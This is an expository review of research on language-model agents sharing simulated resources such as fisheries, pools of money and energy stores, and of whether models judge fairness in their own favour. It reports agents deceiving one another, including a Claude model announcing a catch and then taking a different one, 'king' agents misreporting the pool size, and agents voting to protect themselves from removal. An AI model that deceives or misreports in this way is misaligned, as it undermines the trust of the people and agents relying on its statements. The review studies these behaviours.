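No two parties to a real fishery are in exactly the same position, so it is hard to know how much overuse would remain if nobody had a claim to a larger share. Researchers can find out by giving several copies of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, the same instructions and the same rights to a simulated fish stock. Each copy acts as an agent, reading a description of the situation and replying with how much it takes. If such groups still ruin the stock, unequal claims can't be the reason.

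### The simulated lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that several later studies build on. Five agents fish a lake that can hold 100 tonnes. At the start of each month, every agent privately chooses a catch, from zero to the whole stock. The program carries out all five choices at once, then tells everyone what each agent took. The agents discuss the result in ordinary language, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it collapses for good. Otherwise the run ends after 12 months.

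The lake regrows like the doubling stock in the earlier example, so the safe harvest from a full lake is 50 tonnes, or 10 per agent. Each agent catches 120 tonnes in a year if they all take 10 tonnes a month, but only about 20 if they empty the lake in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues also used the same arithmetic in two other settings, a pasture that shepherds share and a river that factory owners pollute. They worded the instructions to avoid pushing the agents towards either cooperation or greed. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a later study of unequal power, points out that every GovSim agent has the same role and the same right to extract. The usual fairness rules therefore all give each agent 10 tonnes, and no agent has a reason to prefer one rule over another.

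### Results from 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each setting.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months | Average catch per agent (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight other models | none | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

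Only five of the 13 models in the main results ever kept the resource going for the full year. With most of the others, the five agents used up nearly all of the 100-unit stock in the first month, taking an average of almost 20 units each.

Biased fairness judgments would have to be extreme to cause a collapse in the first month. For the agents to take 100 tonnes when 50 is safe, the group egocentrism index would have to be 2, which means each of five identical agents would call two-fifths of the safe harvest its fair share. In the 1996 fishery experiment, the index for students with equal positions was 1.14 before discussion. Five agents with that index would take 57 tonnes from a full lake. By the earlier formulas, about 16 tonnes would be left after 12 months if they kept taking the same fraction, and the lake would collapse at the third harvest if they kept taking 57 tonnes. So overclaiming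 at the students' level can't explain the collapses in the first month, although it could explain some of the slower ones.

The models also did better with fish than with sheep or pollution, although the stock regrows by the same rule in all three settings. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because an agent has to keep track of only one quantity, whereas a shepherd has to think about both sheep and grass. Difficulty in working out the consequences could well get worse when the fish become sheep, but there is no obvious reason why a biased sense of fairness would.

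Piatti and colleagues gave the models sets of 150 problems about the simulation. When a model had to choose a harvest without interacting with a group, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how long the models' groups lasted. Of the explanations for overuse set out earlier, only a failure to understand regrowth would also lead a sole owner to make this mistake.

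I put more weight on the 30 per cent than on the correlation, because better models tend to be better at everything. Scores on a test in which the models had to estimate the safe limit from their beliefs about what the others would do accounted for 82 per cent of the variation, so groups may also have failed because their members predicted one another badly.

Deliberate greed was also harmful. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a sustainable routine before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average catch from 66 to 35 units. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

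### Discussion and a safe number

When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four models that had lasted the year in more than a tenth of their runs, overuse rose by 22 per cent. This figure is hard to convert into tonnes because the measure counts how many catches exceed the sustainability threshold, not by how much. The formula as printed compares a single agent's catch with the safe harvest for the whole group, so five catches of 20 tonnes would empty the lake without counting as overuse.

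In most of the conversations, the agents settled on a limit at or below the safe limit. Agreeing is easier for identical agents than for the mackerel states, because once the agents know the safe total, they only have to divide it by five. But the first discussion comes after the first harvest, so it could not help the groups that emptied the lake in month one.

The agents' conversations are some evidence against egocentric claims. GPT-4 Turbo classified about 54 per cent of their statements as negotiation, 45 per cent as information, and only 1 per cent in a category that includes excusing one's own behaviour and punishing others. An agent that had caught more than the rest usually avoided the subject rather than arguing for a larger share. Someone who sincerely believed they deserved a larger share would be more likely to defend it, as the European Union and Iceland do. But a human annotator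 agreed with only 72 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's labels in a sample of 100.

The researchers also tried universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They added to each agent's memory a statement that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, groups lasted four months longer and each agent caught 29 more units.

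The sentence also contained the answer, because the program had calculated the amount and filled it in. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, repeated the experiment with newer small models and again found that the sentence helped. They concluded that most of the improvement came from the number and little from the moral principle. Across a wider set of prompts, explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical appeals.

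The agents held back as soon as they learned the limit, which fits ignorance of the safe harvest much better than it fits biased claims. The four fleets in the earlier example knew their limit and still exceeded it, and these agents don't seem to have that problem. But the result doesn't rule out distrust, because the number may also have helped by giving all five agents the same obvious figure to settle on.

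*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports that the weakest models, two small versions of Llama 2, exhausted the fishery in the first month even after reading the extra sentence that gave them a number.

### Newer models

The 2025 reproduction confirmed which of the original models succeeded and which failed. Among the models it added, DeepSeek-V3 did as well as GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4o mini and every Qwen model failed. Silverio and colleagues then found that some much smaller models, in particular DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could sustain the resource, so the claim that only the largest models succeed was out of date within two years.

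Rehm (2026) reports the most recent results on the lake game with equal positions in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*. He ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, five times each. In his version, every agent needs 7 tonnes a round. An agent can cover a shortfall from its savings, but it drops out of the game if they run out.

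In the standard lake, where agents could talk but could not make binding laws, 29 of the 40 runs lasted all 12 rounds, and in 21 of them nobody dropped out. Eleven groups lost the lake even though an equal share of the safe harvest would have given each agent 3 tonnes more than it needed. The survival rate of 72.5 per cent is higher than GPT-4o's 53 per cent, but Rehm used only the fishery, which had been the easiest of the three settings, and the minimum need makes it a different game.

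Rehm also ran a version in which the lake's capacity shrank to 56 tonnes. The safe harvest then fell to 28 tonnes, or 5.6 per agent, which is less than any of them needed. Only 8 of the 40 groups without laws lasted 12 rounds, and every group either collapsed or lost at least one member to poverty. An equal division is still easy to calculate, but it can't sustain all five agents unless they have savings.

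There appear to be no published results on the lake for the strongest models of late 2026. Most of the newer models in these studies are small or inexpensive versions, so a stronger model might do much better.

### Predicting what the others will take

In *Theory of Scene* (2026), Yuan, Fang and colleagues removed the discussions, so each agent had to decide how much to take by thinking about the situation or about the other four. They tested several ways of instructing the agents to reason. All the agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B.

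| Method | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Predict the others, then respond | 7.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Infer the others' intentions | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Test hypotheses about the others | 9.7 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Work out a division from the shared situation | 11.9 | 8.6 | 10.1 |

The figures are the average number of rounds survived out of 12, converted from percentages, over 50 games in each setting. Yuan and colleagues propose the last method, which tells each agent to ask whether the agents are competing for the same thing and, if so, to work out a division that all of them would reach from the same facts. In the example they print, all five agents take 10 tonnes in the first month without communicating.

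Yuan and colleagues argue that prediction does harm because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. This resembles the reactive egoism of the people in the chocolate-chip contest. But distrust can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that made no predictions also depleted the lake, and did so sooner than the agents using two of the three prediction methods.

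In a further test that gives better evidence about prediction, Yuan and colleagues gave the predicting agents the same guidance about dividing a contested resource, but still had them base their choices on their predictions. Averaged over the three settings, their groups lasted 4.7 rounds with the guidance and 3.9 without it, compared with 10.2 for the proposed method. The guidance helped little while each agent still responded to what it expected the others to take.

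The researchers also removed the part of the instructions that asks whether the agents are competing for the same resource. The agents then tended to divide the full capacity of 100 units, and the average fell to 7.0 rounds. Five equal shares of the 100 tonnes are compatible with one another, but they add up to twice what the lake can replace. In the earlier equation, the index would be 1 and the estimated limit would be double the true one.

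The proposed method's success doesn't show that agents settle on equal shares unprompted, because the instructions tell them to look for a way to divide the resource.

### A shared energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) replaced the lake with a shared store of electricity. Four agents each need 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and have 7.25 kWh of their own left over from the day. Unless they use less, they have to take the remaining 2.75 kWh each, or 11 kWh in total, from the store. The store refills by itself, fastest when it is half full. The agents can't talk or see what the others have taken.

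The researchers varied only how fast the store refilled. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, always with four copies of the same model. When the store could replace at least 11 kWh a round, all three models kept it at or very near a healthy level. When it could replace only 10 or 9.17 kWh, they all overdrew it. In 29 of the 30 runs at 9.17 kWh, the models practically emptied the store within 24 rounds.

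A small cut by each agent would have prevented this. The gap between 11 and 9.17 kWh is 1.83 kWh a night, or about 0.46 kWh per agent, less than 5 per cent of what each one needed. All four had the same needs, so an equal cut was the obvious choice, and they had been warned in their instructions that heavy use could reduce what the group had later.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the outcome a coordination failure because the agents' separate choices caused avoidable harm. They showed it was avoidable by calculating that a planner who set one policy for all four agents, based on their combined service, would keep the store healthy.

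They then made the same calculation for four agents that each cared only about their own service. If these agents valued service in the next round at 95 per cent of service now, they also preserved the store. If they valued it at 90 per cent, they drained it much as the language models did. The difference compounds, so service ten rounds ahead is worth about 60 per cent of present service in the first case and 35 per cent in the second. In these calculations, self-interested agents drained the store only when they were also impatient.

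That comparison does not show how the models arrived at their pattern of use. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues caution that poor planning, a partial understanding of how the store refills and a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern. With 9.17 kWh of replacement, longer reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall below the healthy level from 46 to 10 per cent. GPT and Grok did not reliably improve, so a lack of time to do the arithmetic does not fully explain the failure.

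### Hundreds of agents

When five fishers share a lake, they can notice the damage from one person's extra catch, but in a large group that damage is almost invisible. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups of up to 256 agents. They asked three models to write a strategy on behalf of a selfish or a public-spirited user and then turn it into code. In their resource game, each player takes either a restrained amount or twice that amount.

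In a group of four with a full stock of 16 units, a restrained player takes 2 units and a greedy one takes 4. If one player is greedy, the stock grows back to only 13.5, and everyone's next catch shrinks by about 16 per cent. In a group of 64 with a full stock of 256, one greedy player still gets 2 extra units, but the stock grows back to 254, a loss of less than 1 per cent.

Willis and colleagues simulated a population of 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of higher earners. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the population earned little in total. The incentives were enough to produce this outcome without anyone misjudging regrowth or fairness. But the researchers supplied the selfish attitude, so the result doesn't show how greedy the models would be without that instruction.

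### The reasons agents give

Agents also write out reasons for their choices, and the published examples contain little about what anyone deserves. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a game in which three agents announce a planned catch, then choose the actual one, and lose the lake if their total goes over 9 fish. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would take none and then took 5, explaining that the others had taken nothing, so 5 was safe and would maximise its payout. In another, it announced 2 and took none, explaining that it did not trust the reported total of 7 to be final. Neither explanation mentions a fair share, but both come from a collection of unusually elaborate lies, so they may not be typical.

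An agent's explanation may also not reflect how it reached its choice. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the agent that correctly took 10 tonnes described the lake's growth as logistic, with a growth rate of 1. A lake that grew that way could replace only 25 tonnes a month, or 5 per agent.

One result in these studies suggests that agents favour themselves. In another part of Rehm's experiment, agents could write laws, including impersonal rules for removing a member, and then saw a preview of whom the rule would remove. Agents running on Qwen 3.5 122B voted for their own proposals 85 per cent of the time when the preview named another agent and 3 per cent of the time when it named themselves. Seven of the eight models showed a gap in that direction. The comparison resembles a swap of positions, but an agent can vote against its own removal without thinking the rule unfair. None of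 these studies seems to have asked the agents what share of the fish they considered fair.

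## Language-model agents in unequal positions

The agents on GovSim's lake had identical positions, so none could argue for a larger share than the others. In the 1996 fishery experiment, people overharvested more when their positions were unequal. Several recent simulations have put artificial agents in unequal positions, most of them by varying the agents' power or what they gain from the resource. None appears to include a question about what share an agent considers fair.

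### One agent with more power

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (May 2026), Abhilekh Borah turns the human experiment on bosses and kings into a simulation called SovSim, which lasts 12 monthly rounds. Four copies of one language model share a pool of $120. Each month they take what they want in multiples of $3, and whatever they leave doubles, up to $120. The safe harvest from a full pool is therefore $60, or $15 each. If they leave less than $12, the pool drops to zero for good.

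Each month an agent earns

own harvest ÷ 3 + money left in the pool ÷ 4

An agent that takes an extra $12 gains $4 from the harvest and loses $3 from its share of what is left. It ends up $1 better off, while each of the other three loses $3. So agents have only a weak reason to take too much.

In the equal condition, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the boss condition, three workers choose first, and the boss sees what each of them took before choosing, with the same $30 limit. In the third condition, a king also chooses last but has no limit, and can take everything the three peasants left. In the fourth, the king also tells the peasants the size of the pool before they choose. This figure can be false, and the peasants' instructions warn them of that. The agents have no other way to communicate.

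Borah tested eleven models, running each five times in every condition. The table gives the number of runs in which the pool lasted into the twelfth month.

| Model | Equal | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
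| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All runs | 52 of 55 | 36 of 55 | 15 of 55 | 7 of 55 |

Across eleven models, the survival rate fell on average by 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king and 87.3 per cent with a king who could misreport, compared with the equal condition. The boss figure depends heavily on the choice of models, averaging 53.3 per cent for six of them and 12 per cent for the other five. A six-model version of *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, apparently covers the same six and gives the largest fall as 86.7 per cent, almost the same as for all eleven.

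GPT-5's groups survived every run with a boss and none with a king, whereas GPT-4o's groups survived all ten runs. GPT-5's boss took about $30 a month, more than half of the total harvest of about $57, and the pool lasted because the workers took only about $9 each. Borah counts this boss as over-using the pool every month because the measure compares each agent's harvest with an equal share of the safe total. But the group stayed within the safe total of $60 until the last month, so until then it was dividing the harvest unequally, not overharvesting.

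Gemini-3.1-Flash's king runs had the opposite pattern. The peasants took more than $15 each every month, while the king, who could have taken everything, took more than $15 in only one of the 12 months.

### How the groups ruined the pool

On GovSim's lake, the models that lost the resource were mostly those that could not work out a sustainable harvest. In SovSim, groups failed even when their model could do this. Borah gave six of the models separate 50-question tests on the arithmetic of the game, and GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable harvest every time, but all five of its groups with a king lost the pool in the first month.

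From the agents' written reasons, Borah identifies three ways the king runs failed. GPT-4o mini's king considered only one month's earnings. In one run the peasants left $78, and the king took $72, explaining that the remaining $6 was a reasonable amount to regrow. The printed instructions give the doubling rule but do not mention the $12 threshold, so the king could not have known that $6 was too little to save the pool. It was still a poor choice, since $6 needs five doublings to reach $120.

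Peasants running on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 typically expected the king to take whatever they left, so some took the maximum of $30. Such distrust is one of the rival explanations for overuse among people. Llama-3.3-70B's peasants intended to cooperate but did not cut their harvests enough as the pool shrank. They took $15 each in the first month, the king took $60 of the remaining $75, and the last $15 grew to $30. The peasants then took $9 each, or $27 in all, although the whole group could safely take only $15.

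None of these arguments depends on an agent deserving more than the others. The boss and king conditions differ mainly in whether the last agent has a $30 limit. Without the limit, the number of surviving runs fell from 36 to 15, although no agent had gained a better argument for a larger share. Unequal power can therefore ruin a shared resource even when no agent has a stronger claim to it.

The instructions tell the king that it has a "sovereign right" to take any amount of what remains, which complicates this slightly because a right is a kind of claim. When Borah replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral names, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly as before. But Borah mentions changing only the names, so the phrase about a right may have stayed in.

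Letting kings misreport mostly affected how the money was divided. Kings played by the six main models announced a false figure in 108 of 115 months, and for most models the figure was usually too low. Their average share of what the peasants had left rose from 56 to 65 per cent. The pool lasted an average of 3.8 months instead of 4.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### The last month

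Borah shows two surviving runs with a king, one with GPT-4o and one with o3. In both, the king took little in the early months and a large share in the last one. GPT-4o's kings took about $15 in month 11 and about $75 in month 12. One of them explained that it no longer needed to consider sustainability in the final month.

A selfish king that planned ahead would do much the same. Suppose the peasants take $12 each and leave $84. If the king takes all of it, it earns $28 and the game ends. If it takes $24, the remaining $60 doubles and the pool is full again. The king then earns $23 a month for 11 months and $28 in the last month, for a total of $281. It can hold back for this reason without caring about the peasants. Taking $75 at the end doesn't require it to believe that it deserves that much, and no one's claim to the money changes between months 11 and 12.

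Agents without any special power also seem to have emptied the pool in the final month. In the equal condition, groups of Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-4.1 and Gemini-3.1-Flash earned $920 in every run. Eleven months at $15 each would earn a group $880, and a final month in which all four take $30 and empty the pool would add $40, for a total of exactly $920. SovSim counts those runs as survivals, so a high survival rate doesn't mean that the agents left anything in the pool.

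Borah describes GPT-4o's king as the closest to the human kings of the original experiment, because it took $17.40 on average in the first month and they took $18.16. But the humans played only one round and had no reason to leave anything for later, so the model's last month is a better comparison.

A few agents brought up fairness without being asked. In the printed examples, a GPT-4o citizen calls $15 each fair and sustainable. An o3 boss, after seeing that the workers took $9 each, also takes $9 to "signal fairness". This is the opposite of an egocentric judgment, because the boss had the stronger position but chose the rule that gave it no advantage. But the boss also reasons that taking more would earn it little and might provoke the workers to take more later.

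One GPT-4o mini citizen comes closer to favouring itself. It calculates that each citizen could safely take $15, but takes $18 because the others might take less. Its reasoning does not describe the extra $3 as fair. If all four citizens took $18, they would exceed the safe harvest by a fifth. The example contradicts Borah's summary figures, in which GPT-4o mini's citizens never take more than $15.

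### Prosocial and individualistic reasons

To study motives, Borah had two people read 360 of the agents' written explanations from six models, with ten explanations for each role in each of the three unequal conditions. The readers labelled an explanation prosocial if the agent considered the others' welfare or the joint outcome, and individualistic if it tried to maximise its own payoff. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86).

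Weaker agents were generally more prosocial than bosses and kings. Of GPT-4o's reasons, 78 per cent were prosocial when it was a boss, 90 per cent when it was a king and 50 per cent when it was a king who could misreport. For GPT-5, the figures were 80, 25 and zero per cent. The percentages are based on very few cases. The readers may also have left some explanations unlabelled, since ten explanations with one label each can't produce a figure such as 78 per cent.

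These labels record whose payoff an agent was trying to raise, not how much the agent thought it should get, so they do not measure egocentric fairness. A king might want everyone to do well and also sincerely believe that a ruler's fair share is half the harvest. The readers would label it prosocial even though its idea of fairness favours itself. They would label a king individualistic if it took everything while knowing that this was unfair, although its motive would be greed rather than a biased view of fairness.

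The labels also can't show whether an agent's values changed or only its incentives. A king can gain more from a selfish choice than a boss can, because it can take more. An agent that always maximised its own payoff might talk about sustainability when sustainability increased that payoff and about its own earnings when it didn't.

Each condition had only five runs, and these may provide less evidence than five independent runs would. Borah set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer to the same question each time. For several models, all five runs came out the same, so they amount to little more than one observation. At higher temperatures, GPT-4o lost one king run in five, while GPT-4o mini still lost them all.

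GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of the eleven models was among the strongest available by autumn 2026. The study included no Claude model. GPT-5 is much newer than GPT-4o but did far worse under a king, so the results give little basis for guessing how a current model would behave.

### Farmers on a river, herders on a pasture

Two other simulations have settings in which people would normally have different claims. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) models farming and fishing on the Amu Darya, a Central Asian river, which ends in a lake in the model. Farmers have fixed places along the river and decide each year how many fields to irrigate, with those upstream drawing water first. The farmers nearest the lake fish first, up to their target catch, and those upstream get only what remains.

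Farmers at each end of the river therefore have first access to one resource, but the two advantages are unequal. Heavy irrigation upstream leaves downstream farmers short of water for their crops and shrinks the fish population in the lake, while overfishing downstream does not affect the water supply upstream.

In one version of the model, a language model plays each farmer. The farmer learns how much water to expect, what its last harvest yielded, how much income it needs to live on, and how much water and money each field requires. It is also instructed to be altruistic, rational or balanced. It must then choose the best number of fields. The farmers are unequal mainly in power, although people in the downstream farmers' position could also claim a share because they depend on the lake. But the farmer does not say what share would be fair, only how many fields it chooses, and the information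 that Shi and colleagues list does not include its neighbours' needs.

Shi and colleagues compared modelling methods by putting language-model farmers, farmers with fixed rules and farmers whose choices came from game theory on the same river. The groups behaved very differently, so if one version of the river ran dry, the modelling method might be the cause. Their main results do not show whether unequal positions led to overuse. They did find that changing the farmers' payoffs with a tax shaped behaviour more effectively than instructing a language model to have particular values.

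The Computational Model Library's *MASTOC-LLM* (May 2026) is a simulation of three herders who share a pasture. Each herder reads about the state of the grass, its own herd and what the others have done, then adds cows, removes cows or does nothing. Each herder also gives a reason for its decision and, in some versions, sends its neighbours a short message.

The herders are described as heterogeneous, but without details of how they differ. A herder that starts with a larger herd could base a claim on it, much as a fisher could on past catch, but herders that differ only in temperament have no unequal claims. The herders do not state what shares they consider fair. Preliminary runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek R1 collapsed in four recurring ways, including "Defection Cascade" and "Overshoot-Panic". The timing of the collapse depended on how much the herders remembered,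 whether they could communicate and how developers had trained the model.

Overuse occurred among unequal herders, but it can't be attributed to their inequality without results from three identical herders for comparison. The library published three versions of the model in two days, and the latest corrects a mathematical error in the rule for herders that don't use a language model.

### When one agent values the resource more

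Someone who gets more benefit from each unit has a reason to ask for more of them. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, vary this kind of difference, so their study is closer to unequal claims than SovSim is. Their agents run on Gemini Pro. In one game they bid for shares of a network's capacity, and in another they each choose a quantity *x* and earn

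x × (b − X)

where *b* is the value of a unit to that agent and *X* is the total quantity that all the agents choose. Every unit that one agent adds makes all the other units less profitable.

If two agents both value a unit at 15, they earn the most together by choosing 3.75 each, which gives each of them about 28. If each makes the most profitable response to the other, they both end up choosing 5 and earn 25 each. The total they choose is then a third higher than the total that earns them the most, which resembles overharvesting. In one run, the agents started at 5 and both reached 3.75 by the fifth round without exchanging messages. In the last round of another test, an agent went back to the most profitable response, much as GPT-4o's king did.

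Yao and colleagues then gave the two agents different values of *b*. When the difference was small, the agents still acted symmetrically, although one of them could have earned more by responding selfishly. When it was large, each agent in effect played its selfish best response. The change was sudden, but Yao and colleagues do not report how large the difference had to be to cause it.

Their explanation is that an agent matches the other's quantity until matching becomes too expensive. The cost can be calculated from the earnings formula. If the other agent chooses a quantity *y*, then an agent that also chooses *y* gives up

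(b − 3y)² ÷ 4

compared with its most profitable choice. Suppose the other agent chooses 4. For an agent that values a unit at 15, matching costs 2.25. For one that values a unit at 25, it costs 42.25, nearly 19 times as much. An agent that tolerated a cost of up to 10 would cooperate in the first case and act selfishly in the second.

The agents follow this fairness rule only while they give up little by doing so. If their judgments were egocentric, by contrast, the agent with the higher value would conclude that it deserved more because it could use the resource better, and the other would conclude that both deserved equal amounts. Yao and colleagues found that fairness was central to the agents' written reasoning, but they did not ask the agents what division would be fair, so it is unknown whether the agents' answers would have conflicted.

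The agents may also have stopped cooperating because each treated the other's value of *b*, which it could not see, as equal to its own. When the results contradicted this assumption, the agents gave less weight to each other's earnings. The instructions may partly explain the symmetric play. For one bidding game, they recommended low bids, suggested matching an opponent who bid low and told the agent to punish one who exploited it.

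The agents cannot deplete a resource in either game. The network has the same capacity every round, and an agent that chose a large quantity in one round faces the same formula in the next. The study can therefore show that a difference in values ends cooperation, but not that it depletes a stock.

### Unequal wealth and returns

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used unequal starting wealth and returns to infer a model's preferences. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games, one of which involved a shared stock that could collapse. The model played one to five rounds with a partner that followed a fixed rule disclosed to the model. One player could start with more money than the other, and one could earn more from the same actions, for example twice as much.

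They then looked for the preferences that best explained the model's choices, while allowing for poor planning and random mistakes. In simplified form, a player's satisfaction with an outcome is

m × [(1 − a) × own money + a × partner's money] − q × (gap between the two) + v × environmental outcome

Here *m* is the weight on money and *v* is the weight on the environment. The altruism weight *a* is 0 for a player that cares only about its own money and 1 for a player that cares only about its partner's. A positive *q* means the player dislikes inequality.

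When the models had no instructions about what to value, *a* and *q* were both close to zero in all three games. Their choices depended on their own money and very little on who was ahead. Models instructed to care only about equality had an average *q* of 0.98, so the method can detect a concern for equality.

However, Abels and colleagues use a single weight, *q*, for a gap whichever player is ahead. An egocentric player would object to a gap when behind and accept or even enjoy one when ahead. These two attitudes can partly cancel out in a single weight, so a *q* near zero doesn't rule out a self-serving view of inequality. Fitting separate weights for rounds in which the model is behind and rounds in which it is ahead would test this.

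The models also answered separate one-off questions, in which they chose between ways of dividing money or supporting an environmental cause. In their answers, all three gave about equal weight to their own money and their partner's. They were much more selfish in the games, even in the final round, when planning ahead no longer mattered. The one-off questions asked the models what they would choose rather than what they considered fair. Still, people in the chocolate-chip contest also took more than their answers implied, and a model's opinion about a fair share may predict its harvest equally poorly.

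In the game with a shared stock, selfishness did not necessarily lead to overuse. Harvesting became less profitable as the players put more effort into it, so a player pursuing only money often had a reason to limit its effort. The partner followed a fixed rule and made no judgment about fairness, so the two players' claims could not add up to too much.

### When a rule of equality rewards defection

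An agent designed to favor equality can also do damage when positions are unequal. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement-learning agents, which try out actions and repeat those that bring rewards. These agents are not language models and hold no opinions. Their designers can make them behave more fairly by reducing an agent's reward whenever it earns more or less than the others.

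The penalty works well if the agents are identical, because an agent that earns more than the rest has probably taken advantage of them. Demir and colleagues use a version of the prisoner's dilemma to show how it can go wrong. Each of two prisoners can stay silent, which helps the other, or confess. The second prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to any sentence.

| | First prisoner's sentence | Second prisoner's sentence |
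|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 1 year | 6 years |
| Only the second confesses | 3 years | 5 years |
| Only the first confesses | 0 years | 8 years |
| Both confess | 2 years | 7 years |

Suppose the penalty is one year for every year of difference between the sentences, and the first prisoner stays silent. If the second also stays silent, he gets six years plus a penalty of five, for a total of 11. If he confesses, he gets five years plus a penalty of two, for a total of seven. Confessing therefore saves him four years, compared with one year without the penalty.

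Without the previous conviction, the same penalty would have encouraged the second prisoner to stay silent. Staying silent would bring one year in prison and no penalty, while confessing would bring no prison time and a penalty of three. The rule therefore encourages cooperation between equals but defection when one agent is worse off, because that agent can reduce the gap by harming the other.

Demir and colleagues correct this by measuring each agent's reward against the best and worst it could have received. If both prisoners stay silent, each is two-thirds of the way from his worst possible reward to his best, so there is no gap between them to penalise. They also hold agents with a greater effect on their surroundings to a higher standard. They report that in dilemmas with unequal agents, cooperation emerged faster with their method than with existing ones.

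The agents in this study had unequal rewards. The researchers built a fairness rule into the agents rather than asking them what shares would be fair. Applying that rule equally to everyone led to defection, without any bias towards oneself. Similarly, a small fishing fleet could take more fish because it wanted to earn as much as a large one. Judging each fleet's earnings against the range of what it could earn would remove that reason to overfish, but the fleets would first have to agree on the ranges. Each fleet would gain by overstating the most it could have earned, because it would then seem to have sacrificed more.

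## Whether language models judge fairness in their own favour

The simulations of shared resources recorded how much agents took, but nobody asked the agents what they considered fair. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked models for fair divisions, and in some questions the model was one of the recipients.

### Judging as an outsider and as a recipient

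Hosseini and Khanna used ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire study by Herreiner and Puppe. Each problem describes a few people, between three and six items, and how many points each item is worth to each person. Some also include a small sum of money. The respondent has to find the fairest division and may leave items unassigned. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered every problem 100 times.

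A smaller example by Hosseini and Khanna shows how "fairest" can have several meanings. Ann values three items at 45, 20 and 35 points, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25 (the names are added here). The total is highest if Ann gets the first and third items and Ben gets the second, for 80 and 40 points. Whoever is worse off does best if Ann gets only the first item and Ben gets the other two, for 45 and 65 points. They can get equal points, 35 each, only if Ann takes the third item, Ben takes the first, and they throw the second away.

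Across the ten problems, people made the outcomes as equal as possible in 31 per cent of their answers, while the models did so in only 6.5 to 8.5 per cent of theirs, depending on the model.

Hosseini and Khanna tested for self-serving bias by telling the model that it was one of the three recipients in each of two problems. The table compares each model's most frequent answers. The first number in each cell is what the person received when the model judged as an outsider, and the second is what they received when the model took their place.

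| Model | Problem 1, person 2 | Problem 1, person 3 | Problem 2, person 2 | Problem 2, person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93 → 48 | 20 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 52 → 97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93 → 93 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 97 → 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 → 48 | 43 → 23 | 60 → 40 | 52 → 54 |
| GPT-4o | 48 → 48 | 43 → 52 | 60 → 20 | 52 → 54 |

In these 16 comparisons, taking the role raised the person's payoff five times, lowered it four times and made no difference seven times. On average the payoff fell by about four points. Hosseini and Khanna call the results mixed, with self-serving bias in some answers and self-sacrifice in others.

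Several of the answers don't fit either description well. As person 2 in Problem 1, Gemini gave up an item worth 45 points to itself, but the other two people received the same as before. Claude did the same as person 3 with an item worth 20 points. Gemini's rise from 52 to 97 was not necessarily selfish, because Llama, when it had no stake, had most often chosen almost the same division as the fairest. The clearest sacrifice was GPT-4o's in Problem 2, where it gave up 40 points and person 3 gained 45.

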